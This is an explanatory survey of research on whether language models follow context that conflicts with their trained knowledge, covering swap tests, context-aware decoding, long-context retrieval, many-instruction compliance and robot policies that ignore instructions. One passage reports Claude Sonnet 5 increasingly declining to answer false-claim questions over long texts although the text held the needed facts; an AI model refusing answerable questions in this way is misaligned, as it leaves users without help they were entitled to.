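In one rewritten GenEval prompt, "two backpacks" becomes a black backpack and a navy one, side by side on a wooden floor. Every image generated from that version should show those colours, although the user never asked for them. The images will vary as much as they should only if the rewriter adds different details in the right proportions, and language models are bad at making random choices like this.

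## Does a language model follow the text it is given?

Current language models nearly always follow a short passage that contradicts what they learned in training, if nothing else in the prompt competes with it. They follow it less often when they have already given a different answer, or when the text contains competing statements. The number of competing statements matters more than the length of the text. Models also struggle with long lists of instructions, and even strong models almost never obey 80 rules at once.

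A knowledge conflict occurs when the text in the prompt contradicts what the model learned in training. Suppose a company moved from Paris to London last month and its new handbook gives the London address. A model with older training data has learned "Paris", but a user who pastes in the handbook wants "London". Conflicts are useful for testing because they show where an answer came from. If the handbook had also given Paris, a correct answer would not show whether the model had used it.

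### Editing the passage

The usual test is to edit a passage that contains the known answer to a question, then ask the model that question. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) automated the edit in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*. Their program picked out questions whose answer was a person, place, organisation, date or number, and replaced every mention of the answer in the passage with another entity. This is a swap test. Only the context changes, so a model that follows the context should change its answer to match.

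*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) reports that the seven models in that study ignored the edited passage about 47% of the time. Later studies found much less reliance on memory. In *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (Chen, Zhang and Choi, 2022), models were given many retrieved passages at once, and Jeripity Venkata reports that fewer than 3.6% of answers came from memory when there were 50 to 100 passages. Xie and colleagues reported in 2024 that models adopted a false answer about 96% of the time when a fluent passage supported it.

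Jeripity Venkata attributes the contrast between 2021 and 2024 to the quality of the false text. Swapping a name leaves the rest of the passage describing the old answer, so the result may not make sense. In one example from Chen and colleagues, the swap made "Heartbreak Hotel" the answer to a question about which team the Lions played on Thanksgiving. Jeripity Venkata describes the difference as 49 points, but that subtracts the rate at which models kept their answer (47%) from the rate at which they changed it (96%). Comparing only the rates of changed answers, the gap is at least 43 points.

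The two studies also used different models, so comparing their results gives only weak evidence about the effect of the text. Chen and colleagues concluded that the memorised answers in their experiments came almost entirely from fine-tuning, a later stage of training on question-and-answer pairs. That training may therefore have caused some of the early reliance on memory.

*Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) tested 31 models on a bare false sentence and on a fluent passage of about 120 tokens that elaborated the same claim. All 31 followed the context more often when given the passage, with a median gain of 19 percentage points. Part of the gain may come from repetition, since a longer passage can restate the claim. In one family of models, stating the bare claim twice brought context-following to between 85% and 97%.

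### Three regimes

Jeripity Venkata argues that earlier studies disagreed partly because they tested three different situations. In one, the model is given a document and a question, and nothing in the prompt brings up what it learned in training. In another, the model answers from memory and is then given a document that contradicts its answer. In the third, the instructions state which source to use.

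He tested all three on Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Maverick. The questions covered 450 facts, such as who directed a particular film, split into three equal groups by how often people view the subject's Wikipedia page. For each fact, a program wrote a one-sentence document with a false answer of the same kind. The table gives the percentage of answers that adopted the false claim. The last column comes from a test on 100 of these facts in which he instructed the models to ignore the document and use their own knowledge.

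| Model | Document alone | After its own answer | Same, obscure facts | Same, well-known facts | Told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 85.1 | 95.3 | 71.7 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 84.0 | 94.6 | 71.0 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 96.0 | 96.0 | 94.5 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 53.4 | 64.4 | 43.4 | 70.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 72.5 | 84.6 | 53.8 | 50.6 |

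When told to use only the document, every model adopted the false claim essentially every time. A plain instruction about which source to trust therefore had a larger effect than anything else in the study, at least for Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini. DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Maverick often followed the document even when told to ignore it.

Answering first made a difference mainly for well-known facts. After giving its own answer, Claude switched to the document's claim on 95% of obscure facts but only 72% of well-known ones. The effect also depended on how Jeripity Venkata presented the earlier answer. GPT-5.5 followed the document 98.2% of the time when a single message stated that it had previously given a certain answer, but 84.0% of the time when that answer appeared as its own earlier turn in the conversation.

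DeepSeek V3's figure is low in this condition partly because the model hedged, giving neither answer in about a quarter of its replies. The scoring counted only matching strings of at least six characters, so it can miss short surnames. According to the framework, the quality of the text decides the outcome when a document stands alone, but the experiment used only one-sentence documents and so did not vary their quality.

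Every document in this study was false. Following a false document is a mistake when the user wants to know who directed a film, but not when the user wants to know what the document says. A model that follows documents 98% of the time is easy to update with new information and just as easy to mislead with a planted falsehood.

### Wording, size and training

Fouilhé and colleagues checked findings that Yu, Merullo and Pavlick published in 2023. Their main test paired a false statement, such as "The capital of Poland is London", with a question about the same country. It used 47,299 pairings of 218 countries with wrong capitals, and smaller sets covered sports, authors, companies and languages. They tested 31 open models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen3 and Ministral-3 families, ranging from 124 million to 32 billion parameters.

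Larger models gave the memorised answer more often, with a rank correlation of 0.53 between size and reliance on memory. This is partly because small models had memorised fewer answers. The smaller Pythia models, for instance, could not name the author of any book in the test without help. For capitals and official languages, all but the smallest models had learned most of the answers, so the text did conflict with what they had memorised.

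Models should better remember subjects that appear often in text, and 17 of the 31 models did give clearly more memorised answers about countries that are mentioned more often. The effect disappeared in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that models trained on far more text may store even rare facts firmly. Alternatively, their frequency measure, which comes from general word counts, may not match Qwen's training data.

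Post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, had no consistent effect on the rate of memorised answers. It lowered the rate by 12.7 points on average in Qwen3 and raised it by 20.9 points in the instruction-following version of Ministral-3.

The wording of the question had the largest effect. After a false statement about a capital, Qwen3-14B never gave the memorised answer when the prompt asked a plain question. When the prompt instead ended with "Of course, the capital of Poland is" (or the same words for another country), the model gave the memorised answer 95% of the time. This may be because "of course" introduces common knowledge in ordinary text, so the phrase is itself evidence about what comes next. With an effect this large, a figure for how often a model follows its context is hard to interpret without the exact prompt.

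All of these prompts were raw text without the chat format that assistants normally use, and the models could write only ten tokens. Both choices keep the comparison consistent across models, but they make the results less informative about chat assistants, especially those that reason at length before answering.

The wording of a false claim also affects how often models accept it. Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, phrased each of 3,462 false claims in 19 ways and tested them on open models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. Models accepted a claim more often than average when it was phrased as a command to remember it, in formal language, with an appeal to authority or in the tone people use with children. They accepted it less often when it was hedged, phrased as a question or reported as somebody's belief.

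Some of this behaviour is reasonable. "My brother believes the capital of France is London" is not a claim that London is the capital, so a model that still answers Paris has not ignored the context. Du and colleagues also found that larger models and instruction-tuned models mostly accepted fewer false claims. Qwen3-8B was an exception. Its instruction-tuned version accepted 18.1% more than its base version, which is consistent with the shift towards context that Fouilhé and colleagues measured in Qwen3.

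### Restating false data

Besides answering questions from a text, a model may have to turn a table or database entry into sentences, and it fails at this task if it silently corrects the data. Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, tested nine open models on facts about Czech and Slovak topics, each written as a subject, a relation and an object. They made false versions by swapping in other real names, places or dates, and fictional versions by using invented ones. The models then wrote sentences from the data in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian, a language with about 25,000 speakers.

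Another model, Kimi K3, rated from 1 to 5 how faithfully each text expressed its data. The average was 4.49 for true inputs and 4.44 for false ones, a difference of 0.049 before rounding. When DeepSeek V4 Pro rated the same texts, the difference was 0.177, about 3.6 times as large.

Kochelka and colleagues trust Kimi K3 more than DeepSeek as a judge because it agreed better with human annotators. On 108 texts not used to tune the judges' instructions, its agreement with them was 0.71, compared with 0.35 for DeepSeek, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. But Kimi K3 also favoured texts from true inputs, scoring them 0.35 points higher than people did, and texts from false inputs only 0.16 points higher. That difference of 0.19 is almost four times the measured effect, so the judge's bias could account for the whole effect.

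The choice of obscure facts may also have kept the effect small, because a model that never learned a fact has no memory to conflict with the input. When Kochelka and colleagues asked the models to sort the inputs into true, false and fictional, the best model was right 54.2% of the time, and the smallest did about as well as guessing. Clear conflicts did occur on famous facts. For example, when given the year 2013 for the Battle of White Mountain, Llama 4 Scout wrote the true date, 1620.

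### Copying from the text and recalling stored facts

A transformer predicts the next token from a vector at the last position, and each layer adds to that vector. The components that matter most here are copying heads and feed-forward layers. Copying heads are attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer, that find a relevant place in the passage and raise the probability of the token there. Feed-forward layers work on one position at a time, so they cannot retrieve anything from the passage. They add associations learned in training, such as a higher probability of "Paris" after "The capital of France is".

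Suppose "London" and "Paris" are the only candidates and start with equal scores. The copying heads add 3 to the score of "London", and the feed-forward layers add 2 to the score of "Paris". The softmax then gives "London" a probability of 73%. If different wording cut the copying heads' contribution to 1, that probability would fall to 27%. A modest shift in the scores can therefore reverse the answer, which fits the large effects of wording.

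Jeripity Venkata summarises work by Sun, Zang and colleagues (2025), who found that unfaithful answers arose in some cases because the copying heads lost information they had attended to, and in others because the feed-forward layers added so much stored knowledge that it outweighed the passage. Fouilhé and colleagues converted the vector after each layer into next-token probabilities to see when the choice between the passage's answer and the stored one becomes visible. In all four model families, the two answers separated clearly only in the second half of the network.

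Yu and colleagues identified some heads that favour memory and others that favour the context, and in 2024 Jin and colleagues proposed repairs such as switching off the memory heads. But Fouilhé and colleagues report that Li, Chen and Tong (2025) found a head can swap roles when the degree of conflict between memory and context changes slightly. Switching off a head that favoured memory in one set of prompts may therefore remove one that was copying from the passage in another. The effects of several such changes also do not simply add up, so testing heads one by one does not predict the result of changing many.

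### Context-aware decoding

It is possible to strengthen the passage without knowing which heads do what. Context-aware decoding, which Shi and colleagues introduced in 2024, runs the model twice for each new token, once with the passage and once with the question alone. It then exaggerates the difference. For a possible next token $y$, the new score is

$$s(y) = \log p(y \mid \text{passage, question}) + \gamma\,\big[\log p(y \mid \text{passage, question}) - \log p(y \mid \text{question})\big]$$

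where $\gamma$ is the contrast strength. This is the guidance formula for image models with $w = 1 + \gamma$, applied to next-token probabilities.

Suppose the passage gives London, the model's memory gives Paris, and no other answer is possible. "London" has probability 0.40 with the passage and 0.01 without it, so "Paris" has 0.60 and 0.99. At a strength of 0.5, the weight on "London" is $0.40 \times (0.40/0.01)^{0.5} = 2.53$ and the weight on "Paris" is $0.60 \times (0.60/0.99)^{0.5} = 0.47$. Dividing by their total gives "London" a probability of 0.84. The contrast makes "London" the likely answer because the passage had already made it forty times as probable.

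The method favors the passage's answer whether or not the passage is right. If the London address is a mistake or a planted falsehood, the contrast has doubled the chance of a false answer. If 0.40 was a fair estimate of how far to trust the passage, 0.84 is too high. Strong guidance harms calibration in image generation in the same way.

Context-aware decoding can also produce wrong answers when the passage is correct, because it favors tokens that were unlikely without the passage. Suppose the correct answer has probability 0.95 with the passage and 0.999 without it, while a wrong phrase from the passage has probability 0.05 with it and 0.001 without it. At a strength of 0.5 the wrong phrase rises from 5% to 28%, and at a strength of 1 it reaches 73%. *Two Views, Two Strengths* (Lee, Park and Lim, 2026) reports a real example in which a model was asked who plays Zoey in the film *I Love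 You, Man* and was given a passage that read "Rashida Jones as Zooey Rice". Ordinary sampling gave the actress's name, but context-aware decoding gave "Zooey Rice".

An irrelevant passage carries a similar risk. Jeripity Venkata cites a 2024 finding by Cheng and colleagues that models dropped an answer they had learned in more than 60% of cases when given any passage first, even an unrelated one. Contrasting the model's predictions with those it makes from the question alone would tend to amplify this effect.

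Lee and colleagues changed what the model compares its prediction with. Removing the passage also removes the instruction to use it, so context-aware decoding mixes two effects. They separated them with two altered prompts. One keeps the passage but reverses the instruction, telling the model to use its own knowledge. The other keeps the instruction but replaces the passage with one from another question. If $\ell$, $\ell_D$ and $\ell_E$ are the log-probabilities of a token under the original prompt, the reversed instruction and the other passage, the rule is

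$$s(y) = \ell(y) + \gamma_D\,\big[\ell(y) - \ell_D(y)\big] + \gamma_E\,\big[\ell(y) - \ell_E(y)\big]$$

Changing the passage moved the model's predictions about 22 times as much as changing the instruction, but the instruction's effect was more specific to conflicts between the passage and the memorised answer. When the two agreed, the instruction's effect shrank by 59% and the passage's by only 31%. Lee and colleagues could therefore use a higher strength for the instruction without changing ordinary answers much, and they chose 1.0 for the instruction and 0.5 for the passage.

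The tests of this factorised method covered six open models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Two test sets had passages that contradicted known facts, and three had ordinary passages. The scores run from 0 to 100 and measure how well the answers match the passage.

| Method | Contradicting passages | Ordinary passages |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 60.3 | 74.7 |
| Context-aware decoding | 68.1 | 72.6 |
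| Contrast with another passage only | 66.1 | 74.4 |
| Contrast with a reversed instruction only | 66.0 | 74.7 |
| Factorised contrast | 67.4 | 75.5 |

Plain context-aware decoding did slightly better than the factorised method on passages that contradict what the model learned. But on ordinary passages, it got wrong 7.1% of the questions that sampling had got right, against 3.7% for the factorised method. At twice the chosen strength, it lost 7.7 points on ordinary passages, while the factorised method lost 1.2. Lee and colleagues calculate that the factorised method has the best average unless more than 82% of passages contradict the model, which is probably true of few real document collections.

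The factorised method takes about three times as long as plain sampling, because the model processes three prompts for every token. It also requires access to the probabilities of all possible next tokens, which many commercial services do not offer. Lee and colleagues did not test long answers or irrelevant passages. When they gave the model passages that lacked the answer and told it to reply "unknown", the method raised the share of correct replies from 44.1% to 50.0%. Closed models such as GPT-5.5 would gain little on simple conflicts, since they already follow a single document about 98% of the time.

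### Long contexts

More text spreads attention over more tokens, and even irrelevant tokens take some of the weight, as the padding after short image prompts does. If the relevant text scores 8 and 30,000 unrelated tokens score −4 each, the unrelated tokens together take only 16% of the weight. Adding one competing token that also scores 8 cuts the relevant text's share from 84% to 46%.

Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, tested whether five small open models could retrieve a fact from a prompt. Each prompt contained a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" among other text and ended with a request for the code. With random words, random numbers or a repeated sentence as filler, Qwen2.5-1.5B found the code at least 96% of the time in prompts of 32,000 tokens. When the filler was similar sentences about secret codes, accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%.

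The drop to 11% is less alarming because the prompts were ambiguous. At 32,000 tokens, about 50 of the similar sentences on average gave a different code for the same river, and nothing in the prompt showed which was right. Even a perfect reader could only guess, and guessing among 51 codes would give about 2% accuracy, well below the 11% measured. When no sentence gave a conflicting code, accuracy was 97% or higher, though Liu could measure this only up to 2,048 tokens. The results therefore support the claim that adding neutral text does little harm to simple lookups. They are weaker evidence of how well a model can ignore text that is similar but irrelevant.

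Across about 126,000 trials, attention on the relevant sentence explained between 35% and 58% of the variation in the model's error, while context length explained at most 8%. These are correlations, because Liu did not alter the attention directly. His experiments also cast doubt on an earlier argument that length alone does harm. In 2025, Yufeng Du and colleagues hid filler from the attention layers but still counted it in the position numbers, and accuracy fell anyway. Liu reproduced the fall, but at 32,000 tokens, accuracy on the code task dropped 46 points when the filler was hidden and did not drop when it was visible. The large gap in position numbers probably caused much of the harm.

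Models have more trouble finding a sentence when the question shares no words with it. In the NoLiMa benchmark (Modarressi et al., 2025), a text might contain a sentence saying that Stuart has been vegan for years, and the question might ask which character cannot eat brandade. The model has to know that brandade contains fish and that vegans don't eat fish. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, summarises the original results: at 32,000 tokens, 11 of 13 models scored less than half of what they scored on short texts, and GPT-4o dropped from 99.3% to 69.7%. Small models still do badly. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports that Qwen3-4B scored 30.6% at 4,000 tokens and 4.0% at 32,000.

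Newer large models do much better. Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, extended NoLiMa to a million characters, very roughly 200,000 tokens, and asked models to cite the supporting lines as well as give the answer. One version added a second sentence stating the background fact that the model would otherwise have to recall. GPT-5 cited the main sentence 95.1% of the time and the second 98.6%, and Gemini 3 Flash cited both more than 99% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cited the main sentence 64.6% of the time and the second only 21.4%.

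In another test, the second sentence was replaced with one that contradicted world knowledge, so the models faced both a long text and a knowledge conflict. GLM-5.2, an open model, gave the right answer 79% of the time with the true sentence and 72% with the false one. GPT-OSS-120B, also open, fell from 28% to 8%. Requiring citations improved some models' answers. The Claude Sonnet and Gemini models gained 9 to 19 points on texts of 300,000 to 900,000 characters. Each length had only 16 combinations of sentence and position, so small differences between models mean little.

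A model can find a statement far back in its context and still not use it. In *MWE-ECL*, He, Villavicencio and colleagues (2026) built prompts that opened with a scene, such as a warehouse storing sacks of beans, and ended with an ambiguous phrase, such as "Riley spilled the beans". Up to 128,000 tokens of neutral text separated the two. In the cases where DeepSeek V4 Pro's default reading of the phrase was wrong, it identified the opening scene 98.9% of the time when asked directly, but corrected its reading only 80.6% of the time.

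The other seven models' scores for correcting the reading ranged up to 100%. Distance does not seem to be the main cause of DeepSeek's failures, because it met the 90% pass mark only up to 512 tokens of filler. The models also had to answer with a single letter, most of them without reasoning first, and the prompts favoured phrases with strong figurative meanings. The result is a clear example of a strong default persisting despite contrary context, though ordinary documents would seldom be so misleading.

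The position of information in a prompt also affects how well a model uses it, though the effect differs between models. Nelson Liu and colleagues found in 2024 that models did best with information at the very start or end of a prompt and worst with information in the middle. *Robustness and Reasoning Fidelity of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Granite-4-8B's accuracy on questions about computer code rose from 16% with the evidence at the start to 36% in the middle and 62% at the end. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) argues that most benchmarks of reasoning over long texts don't control for position, so they can miss such failures.

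Strong models may also decline to answer when given very long texts. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) tested five models on a generated encyclopedia of fictional places and creatures, which no model could have seen in training. All five recalled facts almost perfectly at up to 64,000 tokens. At 512,000 tokens, Gemini 3.5 Flash still got between 93% and 100% right, depending on whether the text was formatted as prose, plain lines, a table or marked-up lists. Claude Sonnet 5 got between 67% and 87%.

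Eliav also asked about facts that the encyclopedia did not contain, and no model invented an answer in 5,760 attempts. When a question contained a false claim, models rarely agreed with it, but they refused to answer more often as the text got longer. Claude Sonnet 5 declined to answer 15% of the false-claim questions at 2,000 tokens and 79% at 512,000, although the encyclopedia contained the information needed to correct the claims.

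### Many instructions at once

Instructions are also context, and a prompt can contain dozens of them. Eliav asked the same five models to write a short essay that followed between 10 and 160 rules, such as a word count, a fixed closing sentence, and words to include or avoid. A program checked every rule. The table shows the percentage of essays that followed all their rules, and each figure is based on 160 essays.

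| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8 | 75.0 | 23.8 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9 | 82.5 | 31.2 | 1.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0 | 59.4 | 11.9 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5 | 45.0 | 10.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8 | 35.0 | 9.4 | 0.6 |

Following every rule is a strict standard, since a model that followed each of 80 rules 99% of the time, independently of the others, would satisfy them all in only 45% of essays. But as rules are added, the measured share of essays that satisfy every rule falls faster than a fixed error rate per rule would produce. Claude Sonnet 5's results imply a success rate per rule of about 99.4% with 10 rules, 98.6% with 20 and 96.5% with 40. Each added rule makes the others harder to satisfy, perhaps because the model has to fit more required words into the same limited length.

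Even a few rules can interfere strongly with one another. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) tested how well models follow style rules when writing code. Gemini 1.5 Pro kept to a line-length limit 99% of the time when that was the only rule, but 20% of the time when there were five others. Claude 3.5 fell from 97% to 2%. Both models are now old, and Eliav's results show that newer ones follow ten rules well, though his rules were of a different kind.

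Models look more reliable when they are scored by the share of rules they obey. IFScale, a 2025 test described in Kutomanov's survey of earlier work, asked 20 models for a business report containing up to 500 specified words. The best model included 68% of them. Kutomanov's own test had GPT-4o mini replace certain words with others in a meaningless text, so that the rules could not interfere with each other through their meaning. The model could handle up to 37 or 38 rules while still making 95% of the replacements correctly.

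Measured compliance also depends on how the answers are checked. Kutomanov reports that when Harada and colleagues gave models ten instructions at once, a language model acting as judge marked 65.7% of the answers as fully compliant, while a program marked 21.3%. Compliance rates based on a judge model may therefore be far too high.

Where the rules appear in a prompt makes some difference. Moving them from the system prompt, which developers write, to the user's message helped two of Eliav's models, hurt two and made no clear difference for Claude Sonnet 5. Repeating the rules looks more useful. In a 2024 test of long conversations about images, which Kutomanov also summarises, the share of requirements that models obeyed rose by 22.3 points when the full list was repeated at the end. For rules about format, grammar-constrained decoding is more reliable because it blocks any token that would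 break the required format.

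## Why do some models ignore the context?

A model can ignore part of its context without doing worse in training if another input always carries the same information. In many collections of robot recordings, the camera picture already shows which task the operator performed, so the written instruction adds nothing. A model trained on such data will score the same whether or not it learns to use the instruction. The difference appears only when the picture and the instruction disagree.

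Researchers have found that some robots and some models that predict protein structures ignore the context. More varied training data has largely fixed this in some robot tasks, mainly those where the robot has to pick the right object.

### When one input predicts another

A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a conditional generative model that takes camera images and a written instruction and generates a robot's next movements, often with a flow model. Suppose a table holds both soup and a bottle of sauce, but every training recording from that table comes with the instruction "pick up the soup". A model that uses the instruction and a model that always grabs the soup at that table fit the recordings equally well. They behave differently only when a user asks for the sauce, which no recording covers.

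Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, express this as a limit on what the instruction can contribute. If $v$ is the picture, $\ell$ the instruction and $a$ the movement, then

$$I(\ell; a \mid v) \le H(\ell \mid v)$$

The left side is the conditional mutual information, which is how much an ideal model lowers its average logarithmic penalty by using the instruction as well as the picture. The right side is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing the picture. If the picture determines the instruction, the right side is zero and the instruction can't lower the penalty. It also can't lower the squared error used for flow and diffusion models, because the average movement given both inputs then equals the average given the picture alone.

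A little ambiguity in the data may not do much to teach a model to use the context. Suppose one scene in a hundred allows two equally common tasks and the rest allow only one. Ignoring the instruction raises the loss by $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ on the ambiguous scene and by nothing elsewhere, which is about 0.007 on average.

Training in this situation does not reward a link between instruction and movement, but a network that learned language beforehand may keep one. Lian and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that a model cannot learn any such link. When the inputs disagree, the trained model's behavior depends on its architecture, its starting weights and chance.

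A swap test shows whether the model uses the instruction, because it changes the instruction and keeps everything else the same. Testing the model on new recordings of the same kind isn't enough, since the picture predicts the instruction in those too.

To measure how redundant the instructions are, Lian and colleagues trained a VLA model that never received them. On 24 simulated tasks from the RoboCasa benchmark, it succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 47.8% for the same kind of model with instructions. They repeated the comparison on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four sets of tasks.

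| LIBERO task set | Success without the instruction (%) | Success with it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 90.2 | 97.8 |
| Object | 99.6 | 98.8 |
| Long | 86.0 | 92.0 |
| Goal | 9.8 | 97.4 |

In the first three sets, each scene has only one task. The ten tasks in the Goal set all share one scene, and 9.8% is about what a model would get by picking one of the ten at random.

These figures show that a model can pass most of the tests without reading the instruction, but not that a model given the instruction ignores it, because the two models were trained separately. Training error is also a poor guide to behaviour. On two large collections of real robot recordings, the training error was 0.13 for the model without instructions and 0.08 for the model with them. In a simulator that looked different from the recordings, the model without instructions almost never succeeded, while the model with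 them succeeded 55.2% of the time.

### Robots that pick up the usual object

Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, ran the swap test on models that do receive the instruction. In the LIBERO Object tasks, the robot has to pick up a named item. They asked for a different item that was visible, within reach and present in the training data, and left the scene unchanged.

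Jiang and colleagues tested four policies, which are models that control a robot. π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 are VLA models, while FastWAM and LingBot-VA are world-action models, which also learn to predict video of what will happen next. All four succeeded on at least 98% of the original tasks. The researchers then tested the two VLA models on real robots in six scenes.

| Setting | Policy | Went for the requested object (%) | Went for the usual object (%) | Completed the usual task (%) |
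|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | π0.5 | 13.0 | 86.5 | 69.5 |
| Simulation | GR00T N1.7 | 1.3 | 96.5 | 90.9 |
| Simulation | FastWAM | 0.5 | 98.3 | 95.0 |
| Simulation | LingBot-VA | 1.8 | 96.3 | 84.4 |
| Real robot | π0.5 | 10.8 | 80.8 | 74.2 |
| Real robot | GR00T N1.7 | 4.2 | 94.2 | 90.8 |

The instruction still had some effect. When Jiang and colleagues replaced it with an unrelated sentence, π0.5's success on the usual Object tasks fell from 98.2% to 64.9%. When they replaced only the nouns with random ones, success was 96.6%. An unrelated sentence could therefore disrupt the movement, but the name of the object hardly mattered.

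They also trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to read the requested object from the internal states of π0.5 and GR00T. The probes were almost always right, so the information had entered the network. Their accuracy is not very surprising, because they read the states at the positions of the instruction's words, which include the object's name. Nearer the output, the instruction had less influence than the other inputs. By an attention-based measure, it supplied 25.6% to 27.9% of what π0.5's action-generating part received on LIBERO and 9.7% on the real robot.

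Fine-tuning, the last stage of training, on the robot's own tasks, seems to have weakened the role of the object's name. π0.5's internal states for different instructions grouped by requested object before fine-tuning, but in the middle layers they grouped by scene afterwards. We would expect this from the redundancy argument, since scene and object go together in the fine-tuning data, but Jiang and colleagues caution that their measurements don't establish what causes the failure.

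*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier benchmark, changed the LIBERO tasks in several ways. Models that had succeeded more than 90% of the time nearly always failed when objects moved or the task changed slightly. One model reached for a bottle of salad dressing that was no longer there. It also made almost the same movements as before when its instruction was replaced with "xxx".

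In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) corrected how that benchmark's software passed instructions to the policies and still found large drops. Their results also complicate the idea that robots simply ignore language. In 381 trials with a changed scene or instruction, π0.5 repeated the original task 52% of the time, carried out a different task from its training set 15% of the time, and came close to what the change required only 27% of the time. When asked to put a plate on the cabinet, for example, it put the familiar bowl there.

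Chen and colleagues argue that the instruction selects a memorised movement, which the robot then adjusts using the camera. When they shifted the target by 10 cm, the robot followed it. When they swapped two objects, it often reached for the object now in the target's usual place. In nine trials that combined both changes, the robot followed the wrong object to its new position every time.

The paper's most direct evidence comes from replacing π0.5's internal state with the state computed for another task. The arm then ended nearer the other task's object in 109 of 200 trials, compared with none of 200 without the replacement. It never completed the other task. The replacement state also contained the other task's picture, so this result alone cannot separate the effects of words and image. With the picture held fixed, substituting the state for another instruction still moved the predicted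 action towards that instruction's task.

Policies seem to follow whichever input was sufficient in training. In the Object tasks, the scene identifies the target, and the policies followed the scene. In the Goal tasks, the scene is always the same, so the policies had to use the instruction, but they learned only to choose among the ten tasks they had seen.

In *LA4VLA*, Lin, Du and colleagues (2026) ran the reverse swap test, keeping the instruction and changing the picture. They trained a small policy on short commands such as moving up or down. With the matching picture, 98% of its movements went in the commanded direction. With a picture from a recording of the opposite movement, only 35% did, below the 50% expected from guessing. Without a picture, 63% did, so the policy had learned little about the command itself. However, a missing picture is an unfamiliar input and could disrupt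 a policy for other reasons.

### Making the instruction matter in training

If redundancy is the cause, recordings without it should help. Chen and colleagues added recordings in which the same instruction required different movements in different scenes. In simulation, they mirrored the scenes, replayed the mirrored movements and kept the ones that worked. They also trained on each recording together with its counterpart, summing the two errors in a single update.

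Average success with objects in changed positions rose from 36% to 59%, and success on changed tasks rose from 21% to 28%. Most of the gain for changed positions came from the new data. Training the counterparts together added two to five points on three of the four task sets and nothing on the fourth.

The test on a real robot arm used 400 recordings for each policy. A policy trained on one layout succeeded in 40 of 40 trials with objects in their usual positions, but in only 3 of 40 with objects in new positions. Spreading the recordings over four layouts raised success in new positions to 30 of 40, and paired training raised it to 35. With either method, the policy succeeded in 37 of 40 trials in the usual positions.

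The new data fixed only the kinds of failure it covered. In one task set, the added scenes varied the destination, but every instruction still mentioned a bowl. After training, the robot wrongly used the old destination in 3 of 30 trials, down from 29. When the instruction named an object other than the bowl, the robot still picked up the bowl.

The policy must also be able to tell the scenes apart. When Chen and colleagues mirrored scenes from front to back, the main objects stayed in similar parts of the camera image, but the correct movements changed. Success on the ordinary Object tasks fell from 94% to 24%.

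*InstructMove* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that varied data can make a policy go for the requested object. Its training scenes contain several objects that the robot could pick up, so only the instruction identifies the right one. After fine-tuning on these scenes, π0.5 reached the named object in 74 of 100 test scenes, each with six objects. When Zhao and colleagues named a different object in the same scenes, it reached the new one in 72. In Jiang and colleagues' simulation, π0.5 had gone for the newly requested object in 13.0% of trials. The tasks and robots differ, but most of that gap probably comes from the training data.

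Zhao and colleagues also found that π0.5, when given an empty instruction, still reached for some object in every scene and lifted one in 64 of 100. It did much the same when the instruction named an object that wasn't there. The instruction could redirect the grasp but not prevent it, presumably because every training recording ended in a grasp.

Instructions about position were harder too. When the robot was told to choose between two objects of the same type by position, such as the one to the left of a reference object, the four policies in the study reached the right one in 36% to 51% of trials, about as often as they would by picking at random.

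Another approach is to change the training objective. Lian and colleagues had their model predict movements both from the picture alone and from the picture plus the instruction. They added a loss term that rewards internal action features for helping the network recover the instruction better than it could from the picture alone. Their model succeeded 66.5% of the time on the simulator where the ordinary model had succeeded 55.2% of the time, without new recordings.

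Lin and colleagues cut existing recordings into short movements, described each in words, and pretrained a policy on them without images. Combining this with ordinary pretraining raised average success on real robots to 83.3%, 45 points above a policy with no pretraining, so part of the gain comes from pretraining in general.

A third method, which Chen and colleagues attribute to Fang and colleagues, strengthens the instruction's effect during sampling, as guidance does. Guidance amplifies the difference that the instruction makes to the model's prediction, so it is likely to help most where the instruction already pushes the movement in the right direction.

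These remedies mostly concern which task the robot performs. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) distinguishes instructions about which task to perform from instructions about how to perform it, which a person might use to correct a robot as it works. General VLA models failed at the second kind, and so did models designed to follow instructions better. The paper suggests that training uses language mainly to label the task, so the model has little chance to learn how wording should change the movement.

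*Language2Drive* (2026) offers a similar explanation for self-driving models, where the road and the car's own motion often predict what the human driver did. It adds that only controlled comparisons can show how much of the failure this explains.

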